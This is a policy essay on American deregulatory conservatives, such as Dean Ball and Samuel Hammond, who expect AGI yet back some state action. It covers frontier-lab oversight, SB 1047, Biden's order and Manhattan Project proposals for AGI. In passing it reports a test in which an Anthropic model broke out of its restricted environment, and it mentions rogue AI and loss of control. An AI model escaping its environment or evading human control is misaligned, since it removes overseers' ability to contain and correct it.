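# When expectations of AGI lead deregulatory conservatives to endorse state intervention

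## Who these conservatives are and what they oppose

American conservatives have mostly wanted government to leave new technologies alone, including artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, a small but well-placed group on the right has combined this view with a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, will arrive within years. They oppose most AI regulation, but many also want the federal government to protect AI companies from spies, restrict chip sales to China, speed the construction of data centers and power plants, and test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. In 2026, the Trump administration, which had set out to deregulate AI, began restricting the release of some models.

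Dean Ball, a policy analyst and writer, expects superintelligence and opposes most AI regulation. In September 2025 he told Rob Wiblin, on the podcast of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that the chance of some form of superintelligence within 20 years was above 80%, maybe 90%. He had recently spent five months in the White House, where, according to his *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the administration's largely deregulatory program of July 2025. Yet Ball also supported SB 53, a California law that makes frontier AI developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. His staff profile, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball* (2026), lists an article in favor of mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. When Wiblin asked how someone with his worries could oppose most attempts to govern the technology, Ball answered that early rules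 might lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the world they were meant to prevent.

### What Ball expects

Ball defines superintelligence as a system robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains. In 2025 he expected one in five to ten years, perhaps a little longer. He doubts that a godlike mind would remake the physical world overnight, a stronger view he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He pointed out to 80,000 Hours that companies and armies replace their equipment slowly, and that the United States has nuclear submarines that will not retire until the 2050s.

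He thinks a model is unlikely to turn on humanity of its own accord, but he doesn't rule it out. He worries more about an economy in which output soars while most people lose their place in it, or in which one AI company is worth $50 trillion. He also takes seriously the chance that a terrorist will use AI to start a pandemic. He said sarcastically of such terrorists, "I look forward to suing them," because he doesn't think the courts could deal with the harm afterwards.

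This ranking of dangers strongly shapes Ball's politics. Wiblin, who put the risk of a rogue AI catastrophe at around 10%, suggested that a person's estimate of that risk may predict their views on AI governance better than anything else. Someone who shares Ball's timeline but rejects his low estimate could want far more government than he does.

### The Foundation for American Innovation

Ball and his colleague Samuel Hammond did much of their work at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington. FAI began in 2014 as the Lincoln Network, which held events to bring Washington and Silicon Valley together. It took its present name in April 2023 (Graves and Johnson, 2023, *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*). The reference site InfluenceWatch describes the Lincoln Network as an advocate of free markets, individual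 liberty and limited government.

Hammond runs FAI's AI program and is its chief economist. His profile, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026), lists earlier jobs as an economist for the Canadian government and as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. He and Ball both spent time at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, so neither came to AI from a tradition friendly to regulators.

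Hammond's starting point was the fragility of institutions. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he assumed by default that widely available, powerful AI would be at least as destabilizing as the printing press, which he said led to civil wars and eventually to the modern nation-state. In the same period, he made some of the first proposals from the right for overseeing AGI labs. By November 2026 he had renamed his program "Super Intelligence Policy". In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he called superintelligence an urgent question of national readiness and argued that the best current models already qualify by any commonsense definition, since they exceed human experts along several dimensions. Ball's 2025 forecast concerned a stronger system, one that outperforms people in every cognitive domain, so the two men's timelines are hard to compare.

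On July 6, 2026, Ball joined OpenAI, one of the companies whose regulation he writes about, as head of a new team called Strategic Futures. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) broke the news. Ball wrote in his own announcement, Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, that the team would work on catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, and relations between the labs and government, and that it could propose legislation. He also wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, though he might be unable to comment on litigation, future products or confidential plans. He remains a nonresident senior fellow at FAI.

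Editorial freedom does not remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants one federal AI law to override the states' laws, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy. Still, Ball had set out his main positions by September 2025, months before OpenAI approached him, and they have not obviously changed. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, written for an OpenAI blog, Ball (2026) allowed that a small class of serious risks needs collective action but asked that the action be as narrow and modest as possible, a view he could also have published at FAI.

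### Libertarians on one side, populists on the other

Libertarians hold the views closest to those of these conservatives. The R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, two Washington think tanks, are close to laissez-faire, the view that government should leave markets alone beyond enforcing general law. R Street's guiding phrase is "permissionless innovation," which means that entrepreneurs try things without first asking a regulator. R Street's *Winning the AI Future*, a speech from August 2025, argues that America came to dominate the internet after leaving it largely free in the 1990s, while Europe regulated it and fell behind. The speaker added that 441 federal agencies and a large body of consumer and civil-rights law already cover AI, and that legislators across the country had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025.

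For present technology, Ball agrees with much of this. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), he wrote that existing law could handle the language models of the day, with some difficult adaptation. He disagrees with the libertarians about what comes next. He observed that some people who talk about "AI" expect very good chatbots while others expect machines that can do all human cognitive work, so they plan for different futures. Hammond, more bluntly, calls it a category mistake to treat superintelligence as a continuation of the old arguments about social media algorithms. R Street's speech relies heavily on the 1990s, which are a poor guide if Hammond is right.

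Populist conservatives start from distrust of AI companies. In *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute called the libertarian "do nothing" strategy a fool's errand. His evidence included AI executives' own warnings, a test in which an Anthropic model broke out of its restricted environment, and harm to children who use chatbots as companions. He asked for clear but fairly mild rules on transparency, accountability and fair access.

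Others on that side want more. In October 2026, the conservative-led group Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026). A month later, the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) described a possible alliance in Congress between populist Republicans and progressive Democrats who want to limit the pace of AI development. Voters side with the populists on at least one issue. By Gage's count, local voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections.

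Ball and Hammond have closer ties to the tech right, a loose network of technologists, investors and policy staff allied with the Trump administration. Gage summarizes the network's shared view as the belief that AI means abundance and that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. That view doesn't include an expectation of AGI, and Ball has complained about allies who insist that AI is just a tool and that everything will turn out fine. He also told 80,000 Hours that people who fear an AI catastrophe fit in better on the right than on the left, because many progressive critics of the industry refuse to believe that Big Tech could build anything so consequential.

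### The case against precautionary rules

The tech right and the libertarians most oppose precautionary rules, which restrict an activity because of predicted harm, before any harm has occurred. An example would be requiring a license to release an AI model. Ordinary liability law, by contrast, leaves people free to act and makes them pay for the damage they cause.

Ball objects to precaution mainly because lawmakers don't know how the technology will develop. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills after its training ends. Engineers might achieve it by giving models an enormous working memory, in which case the rules for today's models would need little change. Or they might build models that rewrite themselves from everything they encounter, which would create different dangers. A law written in advance for one approach may be wrong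 for the other. Ball thinks the European Union's AI Act shows what happens when lawmakers take on a technical problem they cannot specify. He caricatures it as a 110-page instruction to "do a good job with AI", after which companies and officials ask each other what a good job would be.

Laws also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Ball pointed to workplace-safety rules that require a person to inspect a construction site, which now hinder cheaper inspection by drone. He expects the same to happen to laws that single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. He also sees little sense in extending today's government agencies to cover AGI, since AGI will probably change how government itself works.

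These conservatives also object that incumbents can use regulation to protect themselves. The tech right usually complains that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and small ones cannot, and R Street makes the same point about start-ups and open-source developers. Ball worries more about incumbents outside the AI industry. Once an office exists to oversee AI labs, he argues, teachers, therapists and actors whose jobs are under threat will try to use it to protect themselves, and the office will stop focusing on catastrophic risk. He cited laws in Nevada and Illinois that reserve mental health services for humans.

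These examples show that professions seek protection and that old rules linger. But they come from job licensing and building sites. None shows a regulator of advanced AI straying from its purpose, because the country had hardly any such regulator to observe. Thayer draws the opposite lesson about incumbents from social media, where he thinks delay allowed a few companies to entrench themselves.

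Ball concludes that government in a democracy should mostly react to problems the public already feels. He said that being 60% or 70% confident in a picture of the future is enough to guide his investments but not to justify laws that bind millions of people. He makes exceptions where the threat is well defined. For example, mathematicians know that a large quantum computer would break present-day encryption, so it made sense for the government to set standards for a replacement early. He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in roughly the same class. According to Wiblin's written summary of the interview, Ball also concedes that government is better placed than markets or insurers to deal with very unlikely catastrophes.

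Wiblin argued to Ball that if the state waits until a danger is clear, it may not have time to build the necessary institutions, and that in a field changing this quickly the danger may never become clear in advance. Rules passed a little early, he said, could at least be tested and corrected. Ball doubts that they would be corrected. Still, his own policy positions have shifted with his expectations about AI. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill, partly because he thought its liability provisions were premature. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Ball concluded that superhuman coding and mathematics were near. The next year he backed SB 53. His forecast explains only part of the change, because SB 53 demanded less of companies than SB 1047 and he had come to understand its supporters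 better.

Ball also said that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is weak evidence, because the bill targeted rare disasters, and both its supporters and its opponents would have predicted a year without one.

### Four kinds of state action

"State intervention" covers several kinds of action that conservatives judge very differently. A government can remove obstacles it created, for example by shortening the wait to connect a data center to the power grid. It can protect a firm, for example by helping an AI lab stop spies from stealing its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. It can fund or build things such as a power plant or a network that detects new diseases. It can also restrict a firm by forbidding a sale, requiring a disclosure or withholding permission to release a product.

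Only removing obstacles fits easily with laissez-faire. Even believers in a minimal state want government to protect property from theft, but when it helps protect a private lab, it also subsidizes the lab, and officials can attach conditions to the help. Many real measures fall under two headings. A control on chip exports restricts the American company that sells the chips, and it protects the lead of American labs over Chinese ones. Mandatory DNA screening reduces the damage that someone could do with AI, but it binds the firms that make DNA and not AI developers, so a person can support it and still oppose binding rules on the AI industry.

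Expecting AGI makes mistakes on any of these issues more serious. A two-year wait for a permit would lose an ordinary industry two years of revenue, but for someone who thinks AGI is five years off and China is close behind, the same wait could decide which country has it first. Theft also becomes more serious, because a spy who copies the weights of a system able to do most cognitive work has taken something closer to a labor force than to a product like a mediocre chatbot.

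Fear of advanced AI can lead these conservatives either to support public spending and public ownership or to oppose them. Hammond's talk of national readiness implies that the state should prepare. Ball warned in a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that a government monopoly on the most advanced AI could have frightening consequences for civil liberties under any president. In his August essay for OpenAI, he argued that this is because rulers have always needed willing soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but a state that can automate its police and draw its revenue from data centers may need very few of them.

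The disagreement is sharpest over restrictions, because the state might do permanent harm either by overlooking a danger or by adopting a bad rule that it cannot undo. Ball told 80,000 Hours that planning around rogue AI would mean monitoring all the computing power in the world and licensing who may buy it, as if chips were uranium. Wiblin replied that at a 10% risk there were less burdensome things to try, such as research into how models work, disclosure by the labs, and automated monitoring of what AI systems do. Ball agreed that all of these would help in a wide range of futures. He was also willing to have companies that rent out computing power check their customers, as banks do, to keep groups like al-Qaeda from getting large amounts of it.

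## The first conservative case for overseeing AGI labs, 2023–2024

Hammond had asked for far more than customer checks two years before Ball's interview. In May 2023 he called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. Over the next year he developed the idea in a filing to the White House science office, testimony to a House subcommittee, a series of essays and a list of short propositions. He wanted the government to watch the few companies trying to build AGI and to leave most other AI alone.

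The Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024) begins with the heading "Oversight of AGI labs is prudent", and its second heading is "Most proposed 'AI regulations' are ill-conceived or premature". One thesis states that a person can be ambivalent about most AI regulation and still favor oversight of the frontier labs.

### Hammond's premises

Hammond started from a short timeline. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a follow-up to the Politico essay, he cited forecasts from users of the site Metaculus. They then expected "weak" AGI, a system that can compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, in 2026, and a version with human-level robotic abilities about five years later. In his July filing, *Developing a National AI Strategy* (2023), Hammond argued that the right policy depends heavily on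 such forecasts. People who doubt that AGI is coming tend to worry about bias and discrimination. He wrote that if AGI is near, those concerns matter far less than preparing for it.

Crowd forecasts of a loosely defined event are a weak basis for policy, and Hammond later relied on them less. In the theses, he argued that even someone who doubts AGI is near should want the government to collect information from the labs, because doing so keeps its options open. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the theses one by one in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*. He added that officials cannot be confident that AGI is not near unless they can see what the labs are doing.

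Hammond's second premise was that powerful AI threatens free institutions as well as lives. In the first of his "AI and Leviathan" essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, he imagined that everyone suddenly had cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could give up on privacy or line their walls with lead, or the state could inspect everyone's glasses and punish violators. He feared that if AI's offensive uses spread faster than defenses, the public would accept that kind of surveillance state. On this view, some early oversight may prevent much more government later.

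Hammond placed this in the classical liberal tradition. In the second "AI and Leviathan" essay, he wrote that he had been an anarchist in his teens and had come to see how fragile the conditions for freedom are. He borrowed the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives only between a despotic state and one too weak to protect its citizens. He also quoted Friedrich Hayek, who held that the classical English economists never argued for complete laissez-faire.

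The third premise was that only a few companies could build the dangerous systems. In his July filing, Hammond estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and GPT-4 more than $100 million. Anthropic expected to spend $1 billion on a model ten times more powerful. As long as costs kept rising this fast, the government would have only a handful of firms to oversee. It could identify them by the amount of computation they used in training, which Hammond considered a reasonable proxy for what a general-purpose model can do.

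He shared Ball's view that detailed laws would become outdated, and he preferred to give officials discretion over a narrow area. He wanted broad deregulation of the rest of the economy, reasoning that legislators wrote today's laws expecting imperfect enforcement. If AI makes enforcement cheap, he argued, every existing rule will become stricter in practice unless someone loosens it.

### The oversight he asked for

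Under Hammond's May 2023 plan, the government would compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture, disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. The government would build its own data centers, cut off from outside networks, for the riskiest work. It would also give outside researchers access to large models and train models for its own use.

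He sorted AI research into three tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biology labs. Companies could freely do green work, which covered nearly all existing products. For orange work, such as developing a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the model weights private. Red work included the largest training runs, which companies could conduct only in secure government facilities.

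Hammond also wanted the government to spend several billion dollars training models more powerful than any company could profitably build, so that researchers would discover their dangers early. He admitted that this risked creating a superintelligence by accident but preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions. He aimed to study and master dangerous systems, whereas some later proposals used the Manhattan Project's name for a crash program to build AGI.

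In July Hammond proposed a more conventional regulator. Companies would register any training run above 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) with an agency in advance, and the agency would oversee outside safety tests. He suggested the agency might also audit the labs' security, move sensitive research to secure sites and make rivals share safety information that competition law would otherwise stop them from sharing. If AGI came within reach, the leading labs might merge their efforts into one venture.

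Hammond opposed "sweeping licensing requirements", which he thought would stifle open-source research without stopping criminals. Like Ball, he expected threatened industries to capture a broad AI regulator. But his red tier also required permission, and it was stricter than most licensing proposals because it applied before training, not just before release. He objected more to the breadth of licensing than to licensing itself. In the July filing, he reserved the strictest rules, including licensing, for systems that pose measurable risks to human life or wellbeing.

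By 2024 Hammond was proposing lighter oversight. His theses recommend safety testing and disclosure for models that cost $100 million or more to train, and call the use of compute thresholds "a temporary measure". Hammond argued that such rules would not keep competitors out, because anyone who can pay for the computation can pay for the tests. Mowshowitz agreed, but pointed out that the risk of failing a test should worry a company more than the price of taking it.

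### Biden's Executive Order 14110

By then, President Biden had adopted something close to the modest version of Hammond's plan. His order of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), focused on "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

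Companies developing such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. None of these provisions required a company to get permission before releasing a model.

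Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and gather information from it for national defense. The rest of the order was much broader. Its eight guiding principles included advancing equity and civil rights, supporting collective bargaining and protecting consumers.

In *White House Policy on AI*, his December testimony to the House subcommittee, Hammond (2023) supported the frontier provisions. He was "particularly impressed" by the focus on dual-use models and called the use of the DPA possibly controversial but warranted. He said the threshold would single out the few companies pursuing AGI and leave the vast majority of AI research untouched, which he called nearly the inverse of the European Union's approach.

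He was less happy with other parts. He asked Congress to keep the reporting rules for cloud companies from becoming burdensome or expanding beyond their purpose, and he worried that new AI boards inside federal agencies would slow the government's own use of AI. He also told the subcommittee that the threshold was about a hundred times the computation used for GPT-4, but his July estimate of around 10^25 operations for GPT-4 makes the gap only tenfold.

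Mehra (2025) made a legal case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, published by the Mercatus Center. Mehra argued that Congress wrote the DPA to secure physical supplies for national defense. Truman and Eisenhower used it to expand industry during the Korean War, and presidents used it for ventilators and vaccines during the pandemic. In Mehra's view, collecting reports on AI models has little to do with producing or stockpiling anything and treats a speculative future threat as a defense need. By the same standard, Mehra also criticized Trump's use of the act to keep meat-processing plants open.

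Mehra argues persuasively that the order stretched the act beyond its usual purpose, but less persuasively that it went outside the text. The act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, which the order gave as a reason for the reporting duties, and Mehra acknowledged that the act has a clause on gathering information. Mehra also attributed to those duties aims such as labeling AI-generated content and reducing discrimination, which come from the order's general introduction and principles. The duties themselves concerned weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the security of the labs. Even if Mehra is right, the objection is to how the president acted, and Congress could have resolved it by passing a law.

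Mowshowitz, who supported the order, presumed that Trump had promised to repeal it mostly because Biden had issued it. Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have gone further than the order. An early version used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The version passed in August 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (2024) reported.

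Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The summary of the bill in AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists yearly audits and a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen developers. The bill would also have imposed a form of liability on them, which *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) tied to "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction.

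Wiener openly defended the bill as a precaution. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he said, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Ball, who opposed the bill, rejected this kind of reasoning.

In one of his theses, Hammond urges states to modernize their own agencies and avoid "an incompatible patchwork of AI safety regulations", though he does not name SB 1047. He could hardly have objected to the bill's scope, since he had endorsed testing and disclosure at the same $100 million threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that states should mostly stay out of AI regulation but defended SB 1047 as second best, because Congress was not going to act. He worried most that California might refuse to give way to a later federal law.

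Despite opposition from others on the right, two Republican Assembly members, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, are among the 48 members listed as voting for the bill in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill judged models by size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings or for critical decisions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he thought it could give the public a "false sense of security" by overlooking smaller, specialized systems. Hammond would have disputed this reasoning. In his theses, he argues that rules based on use or risk sound friendlier to business but often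 reach much further, because they apply to everyone who uses the technology.

### Whether frontier oversight stays narrow

Hammond's distinction spared most businesses in 2023 and 2024. A company that used AI to screen job applicants or draft contracts had nothing to report under the thresholds for general-purpose models. According to Hammond, no company had yet deployed a model above 10^26 operations when he testified.

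The computation threshold worked less well for identifying dangerous models. Hammond told the House subcommittee that a model's dangerous abilities do not necessarily track the computation used to train it. The order's much lower threshold for biological models reflected this, and it could reach developers who had no interest in AGI. In its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, later similarly recommended using computation as a first filter and then testing what the models can do.

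A bigger problem is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. As computing gets cheaper, more and more companies will cross it. As training methods improve, dangerous models may fall below it, and Hammond recognized in May 2023 that officials might have to lower it for this reason. He had also said that the most dangerous models would be out of reach for small developers "at least initially", and in the third "AI and Leviathan" essay he imagined oversight of frontier models breaking down after 2040 because enormous computing power had become commonplace. Officials can keep adjusting the threshold, but then how narrowly it applies depends on their judgment, which opponents of AI regulation distrust.

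Hammond also feared the effects of widespread access to AI, and overseeing the leading labs would do little about cheap copies of their models. He relied instead on better defenses and faster government reform, because he thought trying to restrict widely available AI would be pointless in a free society. Oversight of the labs could at most give the country some warning and time to adapt.

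## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI, 2024–2026

Hammond's 2023 safety project would have moved only the riskiest research into government facilities. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would go further and take charge of building AGI. He forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence by 2030 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

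### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner thought the project would happen whether or not people wanted it. He compared the situation to early 2020, when officials dismissed Covid until the threat was close and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. He expected scientists, executives and officials to gradually agree that AGI was near, and then a shock to push Washington to act. The shock might be a model that helped novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs.

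He pictured something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than literal nationalization, though he allowed that nationalization might happen. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, and the labs would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

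Aschenbrenner described himself as "a big believer in the American private sector" who would almost never favor heavy government involvement in technology. He made an exception for AGI because he expected superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. He also thought no private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal model weights. Stopping one would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, along with physical protection for data centers, and he considered this need for security almost enough by itself to justify a government project.

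He also did not think regulation would keep the technology safe. Once AI systems were improving themselves, he argued, someone would have to make urgent decisions on ambiguous evidence. For example, safety tests might give reason to delay a training run by three months just as intelligence reports showed China catching up. He compared this to fighting a war, and he thought people proposing licensing and safety standards misunderstood the problem. Because of his forecast, he moved from a general trust in markets to support for a state-led project, with little interest in regulation as a middle course.

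Aschenbrenner called one of his arguments "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the conservative thinker who trusted institutions that had lasted. He argued that constitutions, courts and military norms have long restrained the government's use of its weapons, whereas the AI labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He feared that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government.

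This argument is weaker if AI is as powerful as Aschenbrenner expected. He listed generals' refusal to follow illegal orders as one restraint, but a government with superintelligence might need few generals. Ball raised the same worry in his 2026 essay for OpenAI. Aschenbrenner did want Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's leaders.

He also had money at stake. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. By December 2026 the leading labs were still separate companies, but the period in which he expected the project to start had not yet ended.

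### The Commission's recommendation

The idea reached Congress five months after Aschenbrenner's essay. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which many people would call superintelligence.

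The first of the Commission's two requests was that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Congress usually appropriates money one year at a time, so longer contracts would make it easier for companies to commit to expensive facilities.

The second was to have the secretary of defense give a "DX" rating to items the AI industry needs. This rating puts a program first in line with suppliers. Ball explained that week, in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, that the government could not seize private property but would get priority access to every AI chip Nvidia sold, to the chips already running in large American data centers, and to scarce equipment such as electrical transformers. He thought this came close to government command over any resource that officials considered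 necessary for AGI.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might go further under the Defense Production Act, the authority behind such ratings, by compelling companies to accept contracts and controlling the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took most of the available computing power, nobody else could train a frontier model. The result could be much like nationalization, even though the companies would keep their owners.

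Espionage and losing control of the AI were among Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a project, but neither of the Commission's two actions addressed them. Vice chair Randall Schriver and commissioner Michael Kuiken defended the recommendation to Axios in February 2025. Kuiken said it was critical for the United States to be first, and that the government had carried out both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program through contracts with industry. The commissioners had left the details to the executive branch.

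When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government have AGI than the Chinese government. That is a reason to prefer an American AGI only if at least one of the two countries can control one.

Kuiken's case for urgency also relied little on evidence of what China was doing. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on intelligence agencies for a warning. Recent advances by the Chinese company DeepSeek gave this assumption some support. But assuming that China may always be further ahead than it looks would justify a crash program under almost any circumstances.

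Critics had already complained about the lack of evidence. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on the AI race, called the evidence "threadbare". Ball found that "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the nearly 800-page report, even though one chapter discussed competition with China over AI in detail. He suspected that some of its authors had inserted the recommendation as a trial balloon. Kuiken's remark to Axios that he had "put this idea on the table" partly fits that suspicion. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but the vote covered all 32 recommendations, so it does not show how strongly each member supported this one.

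### Reception on the right

Some people close to Trump welcomed the idea. Schriver, a Pentagon official in Trump's first term, told Axios he worried more about American complacency than about a lack of regulation, and he didn't think the new administration was "completely allergic" to rules in this field. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and Trump supporter who advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposed "moonshot" programs for AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project.

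Ball was unconvinced and asked whether AGI would resemble a bomb or be more like electricity, which modern armies need but do not usually think of as a weapon. A Manhattan Project for electricity would make little sense. Many of the military uses the Commission had described, such as autonomous drones, did not seem to him to depend on large general-purpose models.

He also asked who would run the project and whether the labs would merge. If they did, someone would have to choose among their technical approaches, and Ball doubted that the Defense Department would choose well. The commissioners had not explained whether the labs' many foreign researchers could take part, or whether the military would let the public use the finished system. The government was also pursuing antitrust cases against some of the same companies and trying to break up Google, the world's largest owner of computing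 power. Ball was not confident that officials would be better stewards of AGI than the companies already building it.

Ball's doubt that AGI would need data centers costing $100 billion now looks weaker. He held it partly because he expected the next generation of large models to disappoint. Companies have since invested more than $100 billion in new data centers, according to the Institute for Progress, a science policy think tank. But they did this without a Manhattan Project, which gives more force to his question about what the government would add.

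Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to government control of AI on principle. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every version of it, including those from national-security hawks, assumes AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He thinks these choices are better left to competition, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work.

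Ball and Thierer both prefer private labs, but Ball accepts more help from the state, as his work on the AI Action Plan shows. A government can speed up permits or help a lab resist spies without choosing what the lab builds. Aschenbrenner would have called such help inadequate, since he thought protecting a lab from China's best spies would require so much control over researchers' lives that the lab would in effect become part of the national security state.

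### The Apollo program as a model

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, accepted the need for a national effort but recommended the Apollo program as its model. Apollo was a public, civilian program whose technologies found many uses, while the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon. By their figures, each program cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, which would be about $100 billion today.

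They expected AGI to be useful in almost every field, so they thought the country that applied it most widely would gain more than the country that invented it. Their program would teach people to use AI and help small businesses adopt it, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers. It would support uses in education, health care and cyber defense, and pay for research that companies neglect. It would also fund work on safety and security, build national datasets, expand nuclear and other energy production, and try to keep competition with China from escalating.

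Chessen and Martell also thought secrecy would backfire. They pointed to nuclear power, which by their count caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's trust, partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. They warned that distrust of AI could similarly lead to excessive regulation. Conservatives who oppose precautionary rules therefore have a reason to avoid a secret AGI project.

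Chessen and Martell also doubted that the United States would win a construction race. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. Ball had raised the same problem, quoting the analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data center in about six months and gather its scattered AI chips in one place. American chip export controls make this harder, but Chessen and Martell noted that China could use larger numbers of older chips.

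Chessen and Martell overstate the contrast between the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Apollo was also a race against a rival superpower, and Beijing would judge an American AGI program by what it could do, whatever Washington called it. They also wanted to protect expensive models as national assets, which would require some secrecy. Their plan would bring the federal government into schools, clinics and small businesses. A conservative who dislikes government direction of the economy might object more to that than to a secret laboratory.

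### The sabotage objection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would not let a Manhattan Project finish, because China would be in danger whether the project succeeded or failed. If the United States built a superintelligence and controlled it, it might be able to find China's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so remove China's ability to strike back. If the United States lost control of it, everyone would be in danger.

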